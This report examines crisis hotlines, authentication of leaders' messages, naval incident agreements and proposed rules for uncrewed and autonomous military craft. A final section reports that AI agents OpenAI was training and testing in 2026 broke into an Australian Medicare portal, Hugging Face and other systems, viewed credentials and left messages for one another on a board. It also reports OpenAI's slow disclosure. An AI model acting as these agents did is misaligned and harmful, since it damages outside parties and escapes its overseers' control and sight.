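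This kind of contact can continue when other contact stops. In DW's *Ukraine war*, the historian Bernd Greiner said that communication between American and Russian officers and diplomats had virtually broken off during that war. Yet when Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would still give notice of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. New START expired in February 2026, which removed one of the main reasons for the two centres to exchange messages.

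### The cyber arrangements of 2013

A technical incident is harder to report than a missile launch because the government of the country it came from may know nothing about it. In June 2013 the American and Russian presidents announced measures for such cases. *Joint Statement by President Barack Obama and President Vladimir V. Putin* (Obama and Putin, 2013) described threats from states, criminals and terrorists, any of whom might be behind an intrusion.

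The arrangements had three levels. Technical agencies were to regularly exchange information about malware that appeared to come from each other's territory, according to the text the Atlantic Council republished. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers were to pass urgent inquiries to the responsible authorities on each side. If an incident was becoming a crisis, the White House cybersecurity coordinator could call the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council directly on a secure voice line, according to the White House.

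Suppose malicious traffic from servers in Russia starts to disrupt an American power company. American engineers can send Russian engineers the addresses of the servers and a sample of the code without accusing anyone. If the disruption spreads, Washington can use the centres to ask whether Russian authorities know of the activity and can stop it. The two senior officials need to talk only if the answers are unsatisfactory or the damage is serious.

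The best-known use of the centres' cyber channel came on 31 October 2016, a week before the American presidential election, when the Obama administration reportedly sent Moscow a warning about election interference. American intelligence agencies had already publicly blamed the Russian government, so Washington was not asking for help finding a culprit. The episode shows that the channel could deliver a message quickly, but it is little evidence of how well the two sides would investigate an incident together.

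*INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC)* (Gamberini, 2024) still listed international cyber incidents among the American centre's subjects. The addition of cyber incidents is probably the closest precedent for the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026, because it gave a new subject to people who already exchanged messages every day.

### Four American calls to Beijing

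The United States and China agreed on a hotline between their leaders in April 1998. They added a Defense Telephone Link between their defence ministries in 2008 and a line for cybercrime in 2016. The defence link reportedly needs 48 hours' notice, so it is only suited to planned conversations. At the reef, the ministries would not be able to use it until two days after the shooting.

After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Clinton tried to call Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take a call for about a week. In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. By American accounts, Chinese officials did not return the American embassy's calls for about twelve hours.

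In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled several sets of military talks and reportedly left calls from senior Pentagon officials unanswered. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately requested a call between the defence ministers, and China refused.

The balloon is the closest of the four cases to the patrol boat. It had no crew, and China said it was a civilian craft that the wind had blown off course. China's foreign ministry publicly expressed regret before the United States shot the balloon down. The Chinese government was willing to claim an accident, but not to discuss it over the military line once the Americans had used force.

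Chinese officers have sometimes answered American calls. *Avoiding the Abyss* (Swaine, 2024) counts nine major crises between the United States and China since 1949, including one in October 2020, when Chinese leaders feared an American attack before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, then the top American officer, later told the Senate that he had called his Chinese counterpart that month to say no attack was coming. He also said that on 31 December the Chinese requested a second call, which took place on 8 January. The two militaries could therefore talk about a dangerous subject when both wanted to and had time to arrange it.

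### Why Chinese officials do not answer

The simplest explanation for why American calls to Beijing go unanswered is that the person near the telephone has no authority to answer. At a 2026 workshop, David Helvey, a former Pentagon official for the region, stressed that hotlines depend on leaders delegating authority beforehand. Even a resilient system fails if one side hesitates to respond, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026). The Communist Party controls China's armed forces, and a Chinese officer who improvised an answer to the Americans would be taking a personal risk. This explanation fits the hours of silence in 2001 but not the refusal in 2023, which required someone in Beijing with enough authority to say no.

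Silence may also be deliberate. American diplomats quoted in the literature that Taylor and Bean review think China avoids hotlines to keep its opponents uncertain. Steins (2025), in *Securing the Signal*, points to a 2023 Chinese paper on nuclear risk that supports better communication only once broader security conditions improve. He regards this condition as a way to delay and coerce. Beijing said it refused the balloon call because Washington had used force against a civilian airship and had not created a proper atmosphere for talks. China's cancellation of meetings in 2022 is stronger evidence of deliberate silence, because China announced it as a response to Pelosi's visit.

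When a government habitually leaves a hotline unanswered, its silence is weak evidence of whether an incident was an accident or an attack. Suppose China ignores calls after 80% of accidents and 90% of deliberate attacks. An American official who considers the two equally likely should lower the estimated chance of an accident from 50% to only 47% if nobody answers, but raise it to 67% if somebody does. On these invented figures, Beijing would change American beliefs more by answering a call after a real accident than by ignoring it.

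Some Chinese officials and scholars object that hotlines encourage risk-taking, and compare them to a seat belt for a speeding driver. If the United States knows it can talk its way out of a collision, they say, it will send more ships and aircraft close to China's coast. They would prefer the Americans to stay away. Swaine, who spent years in unofficial talks with Chinese experts, lists the difference between preventing crises and managing them as a separate point of disagreement.

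The argument is logically sound but depends on how much a hotline would increase encounters, which nobody has measured. If a hotline halves the chance that an encounter leads to fighting, the total danger rises only if the United States more than doubles its encounters with China. American patrols probably depend much more on military plans and the needs of allies than on whether a Chinese officer will answer the telephone. The four cases do little to test the theory. Each followed an American action that China resented, as the theory predicts, but a government that was simply angry would have behaved the same way.

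Tong Zhao, a Chinese scholar of nuclear policy, offered another explanation at an Institute for Security and Technology event. He said Chinese officials fear that adversaries will use crisis channels to spread disinformation. They might suspect that an American assurance was a trick to delay China's response. Kosygin had similar doubts about Johnson in 1967 but kept writing to him.

China does not seem to object to hotlines as such, since Miller lists Chinese agreements with Russia, South Korea, India, Vietnam, Japan and Taiwan. The explanations are also compatible, because an officer may have to wait for permission and his superiors may then decide that silence is useful or that the caller is lying. Better procedures would shorten the wait but not change the decision. Swaine therefore wants permanent working groups and a shared crisis manual, so that senior officials on each side understand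 beforehand how the other makes decisions. He considers the existing agreements little more than rules for routine encounters.

A call that gets through can also fail to prevent fighting. American and Russian officers in Syria had a line for keeping their forces apart. Steins writes that Russia began to use it for vague threats and, before one attack, warned the Americans to leave a position. The Americans replied that they were staying, Russia misjudged their intent, and the fighting that followed killed or wounded dozens of Russians. American officials have described a 2018 clash of this kind differently, saying that Russian officers told them over the line that the attackers were not theirs.

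### Broken networks and false voices

Leaders often prefer their mobile phones to official lines. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, used WhatsApp to contact foreign counterparts and had to change phones after reports that spyware had targeted him. Walker and Wehsener warn that commercial apps may also stop working in a crisis for reasons that no government controls.

A broken connection can look like an attack. In 1961 the American command that controlled nuclear bombers lost contact with air defence headquarters and three early-warning stations, and wondered whether an attack had begun.

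The Institute for Security and Technology ran an exercise in Geneva in February 2026 in which participants played the leaders of four fictional nuclear powers after damage to undersea cables had cut internet and military communications. As more systems failed, participants found it harder to tell deception from technical faults. Some tried to communicate through social media and public speeches instead, which created new doubts about what was genuine. The findings are preliminary and come from one exercise, but a real government would face the same difficulty.

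Impostors have already reached national leaders. Walker and Wehsener cite a pair of Russian pranksters who spoke to Boris Johnson and Emmanuel Macron while posing as other leaders. The same pair convinced Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, that he was talking to the UN secretary-general. Synthetic speech lets people with no talent for mimicry attempt this in many languages. A false call at the reef could come from a third country that wanted A and B to fight.

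### Proving who sent a message

Participants in the Geneva workshop wanted cryptographic proof at every stage of a message's transmission. A digital signature is the usual method. The sender's device uses a secret key to compute a code from the exact text. The receiver checks the code with a matching public key, which the two governments have exchanged in person. The check fails if anyone has changed the text, for example from "no order to fire" to "an order to fire".

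The signature shows which device sent the message, but somebody may have stolen the device, so Steins would also require a fingerprint, eye, face or voice scan. He rates eye scans as highly secure and voiceprints as only moderately secure, with a high risk of misuse. Voice is an especially weak choice now that software can copy it. He also suggests preset codes for specific messages, such as "No launch detected", to make misunderstandings less likely.

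Governments would be reluctant to give a rival their leader's fingerprints. The sender's device could check the fingerprint and send only the result, but the receiver would then have to trust that device. Even a perfect check would prove only that the president sent the message, and the president might be lying. Tong Zhao's explanation for Chinese silence is as much about false content as false identity, so authentication addresses only part of the problem.

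### CATALINK

The Institute for Security and Technology's main technical proposal is CATALINK, a backup system for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. Eric Grosse, a former head of security engineering at Google, suggested the approach in 2019. The Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) set out a first design, which would supplement existing hotlines and provide a link where none exists.

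Each leader would have a "Puck", a small, rugged computer that does little except encrypt and send short texts. Its designers would publish everything down to the layout of the chips, so that Chinese, Russian and American engineers could each look for hidden weaknesses. This would make it easier to trust a device that somebody else had built. A second component, the Broker, would connect the Puck to the transmission network.

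That network is a mesh, in which each station can pass messages on to several others by satellite, radio or cable. If one path fails, the message takes another. If four paths each have a 30% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, all four fail together less than 1% of the time. An enemy who attacks several paths at once makes the failures far from independent, so the designers want different kinds of equipment and protection against the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion.

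CATALINK was still only a design in March 2026. It would be most useful if a war had already damaged ordinary communications, because the Washington-Moscow link may not survive that. It would have made little difference to the four failed American calls to Beijing, since broken equipment caused none of the failures. The Institute's researchers recognise this, and Steins also proposes voluntary rules under which governments would staff their lines at all hours and avoid using them for threats. Walker and Wehsener regard rehearsals and clear delegation as among the easiest improvements, partly because a government can make many of them without negotiating.

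### What the lines that people use have in common

The channels differ in how often people use them and in who can reply:

| Channel | Routine traffic | Who can respond | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington-Moscow link | Hourly tests | Staff acknowledge, leaders reply | Several crises, including 1967 |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Notifications and contact every two hours | Watch officers, within set procedures | Thousands of notifications |
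| 2013 cyber channel | Shares the centres' staff and line | Watch officers pass inquiries to specialists | A reported warning in 2016 |
| US-China Defense Telephone Link | Scheduled calls | Senior officials, after approval | Some calls, and a refusal in 2023 |

Hotlines with routine traffic and permanent staff have worked better, but this does not prove that the traffic and staff are the cause, because governments that want to communicate also give their officials more to send. Routine contact does not guarantee that governments will use a hotline in an incident. India and Pakistan had weekly exchanges, but neither called the other when an Indian missile flew into Pakistan in 2022.

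Still, there are good reasons to think it helps. Regular tests reveal a cut cable before a crisis and keep translators in practice. First contact is also less awkward when the staff know each other. When Bell helped set up one of Mullen's calls in 2008, the Russian officer who answered gave his rank and surname, and Bell recognised him from technical meetings. Bell greeted him by his first name and patronymic and asked how he was.

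Authority to answer matters most in the first minutes, and governments can grant it in stages. B's duty officer needs standing orders that let him confirm that A's message has arrived, ask whether the boat is still armed and say when his government will reply. He does not need permission to decide whether the shooting was an accident. Chinese and American leaders could give their officers this limited authority without promising to take each other's calls.

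## Scripted signals at sea and rules for uncrewed craft

Ship captains already have limited authority of this kind. For more than fifty years, American and Russian captains whose ships meet at sea have been able to exchange signals with agreed meanings without first asking their governments. Pacific navies adopted a similar code in 2014. Neither arrangement involved AI, and both assume that someone aboard each ship can read a signal and answer it, but A's patrol boat has nobody aboard.

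### The agreement of 1972

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft often harassed each other at sea. After several incidents in the Sea of Japan, the United States proposed talks in April 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction for American crews. The American secretary of the navy and the commander of the Soviet navy signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. Russia later took over the Soviet Union's obligations.

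The international collision regulations tell ships how to pass each other safely, but they do not fully cover a ship that follows another to watch it, so the agreement fills this gap. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (Raynova, 2016) summarises the main duties. A ship on surveillance must keep far enough away to avoid a collision and must avoid "embarrassing or endangering the ships under surveillance". No ship may manoeuvre in a way that hinders the other side's formations.

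The agreement also bans several acts that a nervous crew could take for the start of an attack. Crews may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side, fire flares dangerously close to it, or shine searchlights onto a ship's bridge or into a cockpit. The American instruction adds harmful use of lasers and deliberate interference with communications.

Most of these acts are visible from the other ship. A captain can see that a gun is pointing at him without knowing what the other captain intends. If crews normally keep their guns turned away, aiming one is a clearer warning than it would be without the rule.

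In 1974 the two navies adopted a table of coded signals to supplement the International Code of Signals, which ships of all countries use. IR1, for example, means "I am engaged in oceanographic operations", and JH1 means "I am attempting to retract a grounded vessel". The captain first sends YV1 to show that the next signal comes from the American-Russian table, so that no one looks it up in the international code. Ships can send the signals by flag, flashing light or radio. Pilots rely on the radio, since they can hardly make out flags from the air. A captain who wants to reach a ship whose name he does not know calls "Russian warship" or "U.S. warship".

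Each code stands for a complete message, so a Russian officer can look it up in Russian. Nobody has to interpret or to compose a sentence under stress. But a captain can send only the messages in the table. He may also use plain English on the radio for safety, but then he depends on the listener's English.

### Complaints between navies

An American captain who thinks a Russian ship has broken the rules must report it promptly, and a detailed written report follows within 15 working days. Meanwhile, the U.S. Navy can raise the matter with the Russian naval attaché, though its instruction says these conversations "are not diplomatic protests". Officers of the two navies later go through the detailed reports, including those on alleged American violations, at an annual review. At the first, in May 1973, the two sides extended some of the protections to commercial ships.

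Under the instruction, crews should supply a timeline, a chart of the ships' movements and, if possible, video, which it describes as by far the most convincing proof. The video should show part of the crew's own ship in the foreground, because a close-up of the other vessel does not show how near it was.

This procedure lets the navies argue over a dangerous manoeuvre without either government taking a public position. It also gives each navy a reason to keep good records before it needs them. American officers valued the procedure enough to use it as a model for a second agreement on dangerous military activities, which the two sides signed in 1989. That agreement extends to land and territorial waters, and one of the four activities it covers is hazardous interference with command and control networks.

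### The 2014 code and its breaches

In 2014, the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a forum where the region's navies meet every two years, adopted the voluntary Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. Like the 1972 agreement, the code builds on the collision regulations and on signals and radio frequencies that ships already use. The United States and China signed a memorandum the same year on encounters at sea and in the air, whose guidelines draw on the code. They added a supplement on encounters between aircraft in 2015.

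The 1972 agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions between the two navies but did not end them, according to CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024). Soviet warships were still pushing against American ones in the 1980s. The agreement may not explain all of the improvement, because relations were getting better anyway. The two governments signed their first limits on nuclear arms the day after they signed the naval agreement.

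Chinese warships have also come dangerously close to American ones several times, despite the memorandum. A script helps two captains who both want to avoid a collision, but it cannot stop a captain who has been ordered to get close. Breaking a rule can even make things worse if the other side uses the breach to justify escalating.

Rules that fail to prevent a clash may still limit the violence. India and China had agreed to restrict weapons along their disputed border, and CNAS suggests this is why their soldiers fought with fists and clubs rather than firearms in 2020. The soldiers still killed one another, and some Indians now regard the agreements as nearly meaningless.

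*Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) reports that agreements modelled on the 1972 one have grown in number, and that there is evidence that incidents have too. More navies now operate far from home and meet one another more often, so the rise in incidents does not show that the agreements are useless. A bigger weakness is that past talks on naval risk left out coastguards, maritime police and paramilitary fleets, some of which are heavily armed.

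The reef would probably fall into this gap. B's vessel is a coast guard cutter. An agreement copied from the 1972 agreement would also apply only outside territorial waters, and both A and B regard the water around the reef as their own. Either government might refuse to apply the rules there because doing so might look like giving up its claim.

### The drone over the Black Sea

On 14 March 2023, a Russian fighter collided with an American MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted drone, in international airspace over the Black Sea. According to the United States, Russian fighters dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it before one of them struck it, and the drone crashed into the sea. Russia's defence ministry denied that its aircraft had touched the drone and said the drone had lost height after a sharp manoeuvre. The Pentagon then published video from the drone's camera. The picture cut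 out during a close pass, so the video does not show the impact, but when the picture returned it showed a damaged propeller, which supports the American account.

Shugart (2024), a retired American submarine officer who led the CNAS work on uncrewed craft, argues in *Uncrewed but Confident* that the Russian pilots' behaviour would have violated the 1972 agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew. The agreement requires pilots to approach the other side's aircraft with great caution, but it defines aircraft as manned, and its drafters had little reason to do otherwise at the time.

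Closing this gap would probably not have saved the drone. CNAS doubts that confidence-building measures would have prevented the collision, because a state can break them if it wants to. Extending the agreement to drones could still have helped afterwards. American officers could have taken the video to the Russian attaché, asked which rule permitted the manoeuvre, and raised it again at the next review. Under the existing text, the Russians could reply that the agreement does not protect drones.

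### Rules that assume somebody is aboard

The US-China memorandum of 2014 has the same problem with ships. It defines a military vessel by referring to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and a paragraph of the 2014 code, as Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* explains. The convention's definition of a warship requires a commanding officer and a crew, so an uncrewed warship seems to fall outside the memorandum.

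Shugart notes that the memorandum tells commanders not to shine a laser at the other side's personnel but has no rule against blinding a boat's cameras or jamming the link to its operators. This is a serious omission, because jamming could make an armed boat more dangerous. If B's cutter had jammed A's boat to block an order to attack, it would also have blocked an order to hold fire.

The memorandum also says that neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent. If A and B had signed the same text, it would not clearly protect A's boat. A's request that B not board it would not be binding, and B could tow the boat away to study its records and weapons.

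An uncrewed craft may also lack equipment for the radio frequencies in the existing agreements, and even if it has the equipment, its software may not understand a call. Some rules require things that an uncrewed boat cannot provide, such as a lookout on duty day and night, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*.

The collision regulations need changes too. Somebody has to decide who counts as the master of an autonomous ship, what its remote operator is responsible for and how it signals distress. In early 2024 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, planned voluntary guidance for 2025 and binding rules for 2028, but that timetable has slipped.

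### An agreement on autonomous incidents

In a 2021 report for CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement." States would agree on how their autonomous ships and aircraft should behave around one another, and would tell each other about deployments in disputed areas. Their militaries would consult when something went wrong, perhaps over a hotline.

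They take maritime prize law as a model, along with the 1972 agreement. Between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries, European states developed rules about which ships a captain could attack, how ships should identify themselves and how to treat a captured crew. These rules were useful because a captain at sea was beyond his government's reach, as an autonomous boat may be. The comparison is limited because the boat's software, unlike a captain, cannot consider the purpose of the rules when it meets a situation they do not cover.

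Horowitz and Scharre want the rules to be self-enforcing, so that a state harms itself by breaking them. The ban on killing enemies who surrender works this way, because soldiers who expect to be killed after surrendering will fight to the end. By contrast, submarines in the First World War exposed themselves to attack when they surfaced to follow prize law, so navies abandoned the rules and sank ships without restriction. A rule that made small uncrewed boats easy to find and sink would probably not last long either.

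They suggest that a state could announce that its autonomous craft will fire only if fired upon. If every state did this, a craft would start a fight only by mistake, but machines do make mistakes. Suppose that in any meeting between two such craft, each has a one in 1,000 chance of mistaking something harmless, such as a flare, for gunfire. Over 500 meetings, the chance that at least one craft fires by mistake is about 63%. The other would then shoot back, as its rules allow.

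A safer rule would be for the boat to retreat when its sensors indicate that it is under fire, and to shoot only on a person's order. The captain of a crewed ship might reasonably reject such a rule because there are lives aboard to protect. With an uncrewed boat, only equipment and secrets would be at risk, although a navy might worry that rivals would learn to chase its boats away with flares.

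### What the other side can check

The 2024 rule set differs from the earlier proposal mainly in its emphasis on verification. CNAS argues that countries with so little trust in each other should concentrate on things that each can see for itself, because they will otherwise suspect violations whether or not there are any. Sorted in this way, the proposals from the two reports look less equal:

| Proposed rule | What a rival can check | What it has to take on trust |
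|---|---|---|
| Show lights or broadcast a signal for autonomous mode | That the boat is sending the signal | That no one is steering it remotely |
| Fire only if fired upon | How the boat behaves on ordinary days | What it will do when its software detects an attack |
| Send only unarmed craft into certain areas | Whether a boat it can see carries visible weapons | That no small armed craft are there unseen |
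| Carry no nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft | Very little | Almost everything |

Horowitz and Scharre compare marking to a fighter pilot tipping his wing to show the missiles underneath. A marking light is weaker evidence than visible missiles, though, because a navy can fake it. Even a light used in good faith could mislead, because many systems switch between modes and their own operators have sometimes misunderstood which one was active.

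The rule about firing first is also hard to verify. B could watch A's boat for a year and confirm that it always kept its distance, but B could learn what the boat does under fire only by shooting at it. A rival might be tempted to try a milder provocation, and CNAS notes that navies may deliberately provoke an uncrewed craft to see how it is programmed. Publishing a rule such as "our boats turn away at 300 metres" invites others to test it, so navies should choose rules that remain safe when an opponent knows them.

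Restricting certain areas would be easier to verify but harder to negotiate. A clash is usually most likely in areas that two states both claim, and withdrawing armed boats from them can look like a concession. Shugart expects no agreement on permanent restricted areas, but suggests that militaries could announce temporary ones when tension rises.

CNAS recommends that the United States begin by declaring, alone or with allies such as Japan and Australia, that it will apply the existing rules to uncrewed craft. The United States would then seek small amendments to its agreements with China. The last step would be a fuller agreement that includes radio frequencies for contacting uncrewed craft, a promise not to blind their sensors or disrupt their control links, and a ban on arming them with nuclear weapons.

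The order makes sense because, CNAS reports, Beijing tends to regard trust as a condition for verification, while Western governments usually see verification as a way to build trust. Some Chinese officers have nevertheless shown interest. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel, publicly argued for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI, citing the 1972 agreement as an example.

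### A signal for lost control

The most useful new signal for the situation at the reef would mean that nobody controls the boat. Shugart wants the United States and China to agree on a way to communicate that an uncrewed craft has "gone rogue". Sailors already use a similar signal for a ship that cannot manoeuvre, for example because its rudder has jammed. The ship shows two red lights one above the other at night, and other ships keep clear.

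An uncrewed boat could show a distinctive light and broadcast a warning after losing contact with its operators for, say, two minutes. Nearby captains would then know that no one could call the boat off, and they could keep their distance without needing to know why contact was lost.

This would work only for faults that the boat can detect. If its software mistakes a fire hose for a gun barrel, every internal check may look normal, and the boat will show no warning before it fires. At the reef, the data link failed only after the shots, so an automatic signal would have come too late to help the two wounded sailors, but it could have warned the next cutter that approached.

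A's operations centre therefore needs its own way to send the warning. A and B could add a code to their shared table meaning "We do not control our uncrewed vessel at the following position. Keep at least five miles away." A's duty officer would fill in the position and broadcast the code to every ship in the area, and each crew could read it in its own language. This would be much quicker than waiting for the two foreign ministries to approve a text.

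A navy might hesitate to send such a signal, because it could reveal to a rival that a valuable boat is easy to seize. An agreement could reduce this fear by extending the ban on boarding and salvage to uncrewed craft. A could also use the signal as an excuse for an attack, by switching on the warning light and then ordering the boat to shoot. B should give the signal more weight if it began well before any shot and came with a request to stay away, because an attacker who gave such a warning would lose the element of surprise and drive away its target.

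### How the rules fared in an exercise

CNAS tested its draft measures in an exercise at a workshop in Washington in 2023. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed and ran the exercise, which was set in 2030. China was holding live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and the United States had sent a carrier group to support the Philippines. Both sides had deployed large numbers of uncrewed craft. Schneider divided the participants into groups and asked each to imagine how the crisis might develop, depending on which measures the two countries had already adopted.

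The participants favoured adopting the rules even without China. Shugart told Breaking Defense that the United States would give up little by doing so, since it would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway. Predictable American boats would also cause fewer accidents, even if other boats were reckless.

The exercise gave less reason to expect the rules to hold once a crisis had begun. One or both governments might set them aside, partly because uncrewed craft would be useful for applying pressure without killing anyone. CNAS calls these craft a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, the steps from protest to war. A government that wants to do more than protest without killing sailors could destroy a drone, and the other side could accept the loss without going to war.

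Two collisions fit this idea. In the one near Hainan in 2001, the Chinese pilot died and China held the American crew, and ending the confrontation took difficult negotiations. The collision over the Black Sea destroyed an expensive drone in the middle of a war in Europe, but no pilot died and no crew was held. Two cases with different countries and circumstances cannot prove much, and a government may misjudge how its rival will react to losing a drone. CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* warned of this gap between the signal one side intends and the one the other perceives.

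If destroying an uncrewed boat is less escalatory than attacking a crewed ship, the case for new rules is more complicated. An agreement that gave uncrewed boats the same protection as crewed ships would make destroying one a breach, and a government that might have ignored the loss could then feel obliged to respond. It may be better to write rules that prevent accidents, such as rules on collisions, jamming and lost control, and let governments decide how seriously to take the deliberate destruction of a machine.

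CNAS deals with the problem by letting either country exempt uncrewed craft from every rule except the nuclear ban, at any time and for as long as it needs. This may make the rules easier to accept, but using the exemption would itself be a signal. If A announced during the reef standoff that its boats would no longer follow the rules, B would probably expect an attack. A could reduce the alarm by naming the rule it was suspending and the date it would apply again.

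The evidence from the exercise is also thin. Founders Pledge says the participants included American officials, military officers, academics and AI specialists, but it mentions no Chinese officials. Founders Pledge is a charitable funder that had given CNAS $100,000 for the project, so it is not a neutral source. One participant said that people had probably spent more hours on such measures for uncrewed systems that day than in all the time before.

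The idea has support beyond the workshop, but Horowitz still presented an autonomous incidents agreement as a possibility in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* in 2026. He suggested that it could build on the existing US-China talks about incidents at sea. Until governments reach such an agreement, a navy can publish its own light signal for lost control, fit it to its boats and tell its neighbours what it means. A captain who sees the signal would then know to keep away, even if his government hasn't signed an agreement.

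## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that were being trained and tested by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into outside computer systems. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps by itself, for example by searching websites and running commands. No government had ordered the intrusions, and OpenAI took days to realise what its agents had done in one case and weeks in another.

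### Eighty-four days

In June, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in communities in Victoria, Australia, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a federal health statistics institute. It then turned to a portal that the government agency Services Australia runs for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), the agent got into the portal and opened non-public files.

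Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister tabled in parliament in November.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now OpenAI's security team has a record of the breach | 54 |
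| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

The usual figure of 84 days is counted from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for the first 54 days. It found the incident on 11 August while reviewing old training and evaluation runs, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). OpenAI then knew about the breach for 30 days before the Australian government did.

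Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had held back for those 30 days because it was still trying to establish what had happened, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He called the company's response "not good enough" and said it had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". Ruhee Neog suggested a similar motive for India's silence after its missile landed in Pakistan, though that silence lasted two days rather than a month.

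The extra month did not make OpenAI's first account reliable either. In its email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. By October, Dinheiro Vivo listed credentials among the things the model had viewed. Báo Mới's *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự* (2026), a second-hand report from Vietnam, did too. OpenAI could have sent much the same email in August and said which points it was still checking.

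### A break-in handled as a bug report

OpenAI sent the email at 02:42 to a public address for reporting security flaws. The email described a "security vulnerability" and said a model had read parts of internal files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

Staff at Services Australia found the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily sweep of the inbox. They treated it as a bug report and checked whether the bug existed. On 14 September the agency's head of information security told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". Checking was sensible, because anybody can write to a public address and claim to be OpenAI. But the agency could have passed on the most urgent claim, that a foreign company's software had already been inside a government server, without testing the portal first.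 A phone call from a senior OpenAI manager to a named official would probably have got that news to a minister the same day.

Kwon said staff chose the address because they had been "thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is a natural mistake for engineers, but it can mean that a government is told about a politically serious event without the news reaching anyone who can judge its political importance.

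Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email arrived. The tabled messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to.

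Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach himself in a speech at the United Nations (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). He had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of his "extreme concern" and disappointment at the delay. He also complained that the notification had gone only to a public mailbox.

The first public accounts disagreed about three other government systems. TechRadar listed them as possibly affected, but according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, officials said the agent had only looked at public information there, with authorisation. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some non-public, on at least five federal and state websites. A government that has just learned of an incident will often have to correct itself, and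 a rival may take each correction as a sign that the first statement was a lie.

In the week before the hearing, OpenAI disclosed another intrusion much faster than it had the last one, telling the New South Wales government within 48 hours. Kwon credited new monitoring that raises an alarm if a model misuses the internet during training. The company also now notifies the affected party even when it does not fully understand what happened.

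### When the victim spoke first

Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed the better-known intrusion of that summer on 16 July, announcing that an outsider using AI agents had broken into its systems. It had reported the break-in to law enforcement and was working with outside forensic specialists, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). SecurityBrief UK reported that the company did not know at the time which model powered the agents, or whether the attacker had tampered with a commercial model or used a freely available one.

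OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security team to strange activity on the company's research systems, which at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July the team found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, and said that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. This sequence comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The next day OpenAI (2026) said publicly that its models were responsible, and acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped them before the two companies connected.

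OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in four days after Hugging Face announced it, but took 54 days to discover the Medicare breach. This is probably largely because Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and kept evidence that OpenAI could match against its own, while Services Australia had noticed nothing. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Victims can help identify an attacker by quickly sharing what they have found, even if they don't know who it is.

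In late May, an internal OpenAI team observed agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another on a message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the board or how much it mattered. The company conceded in its August report that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response" (quoted in Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*).

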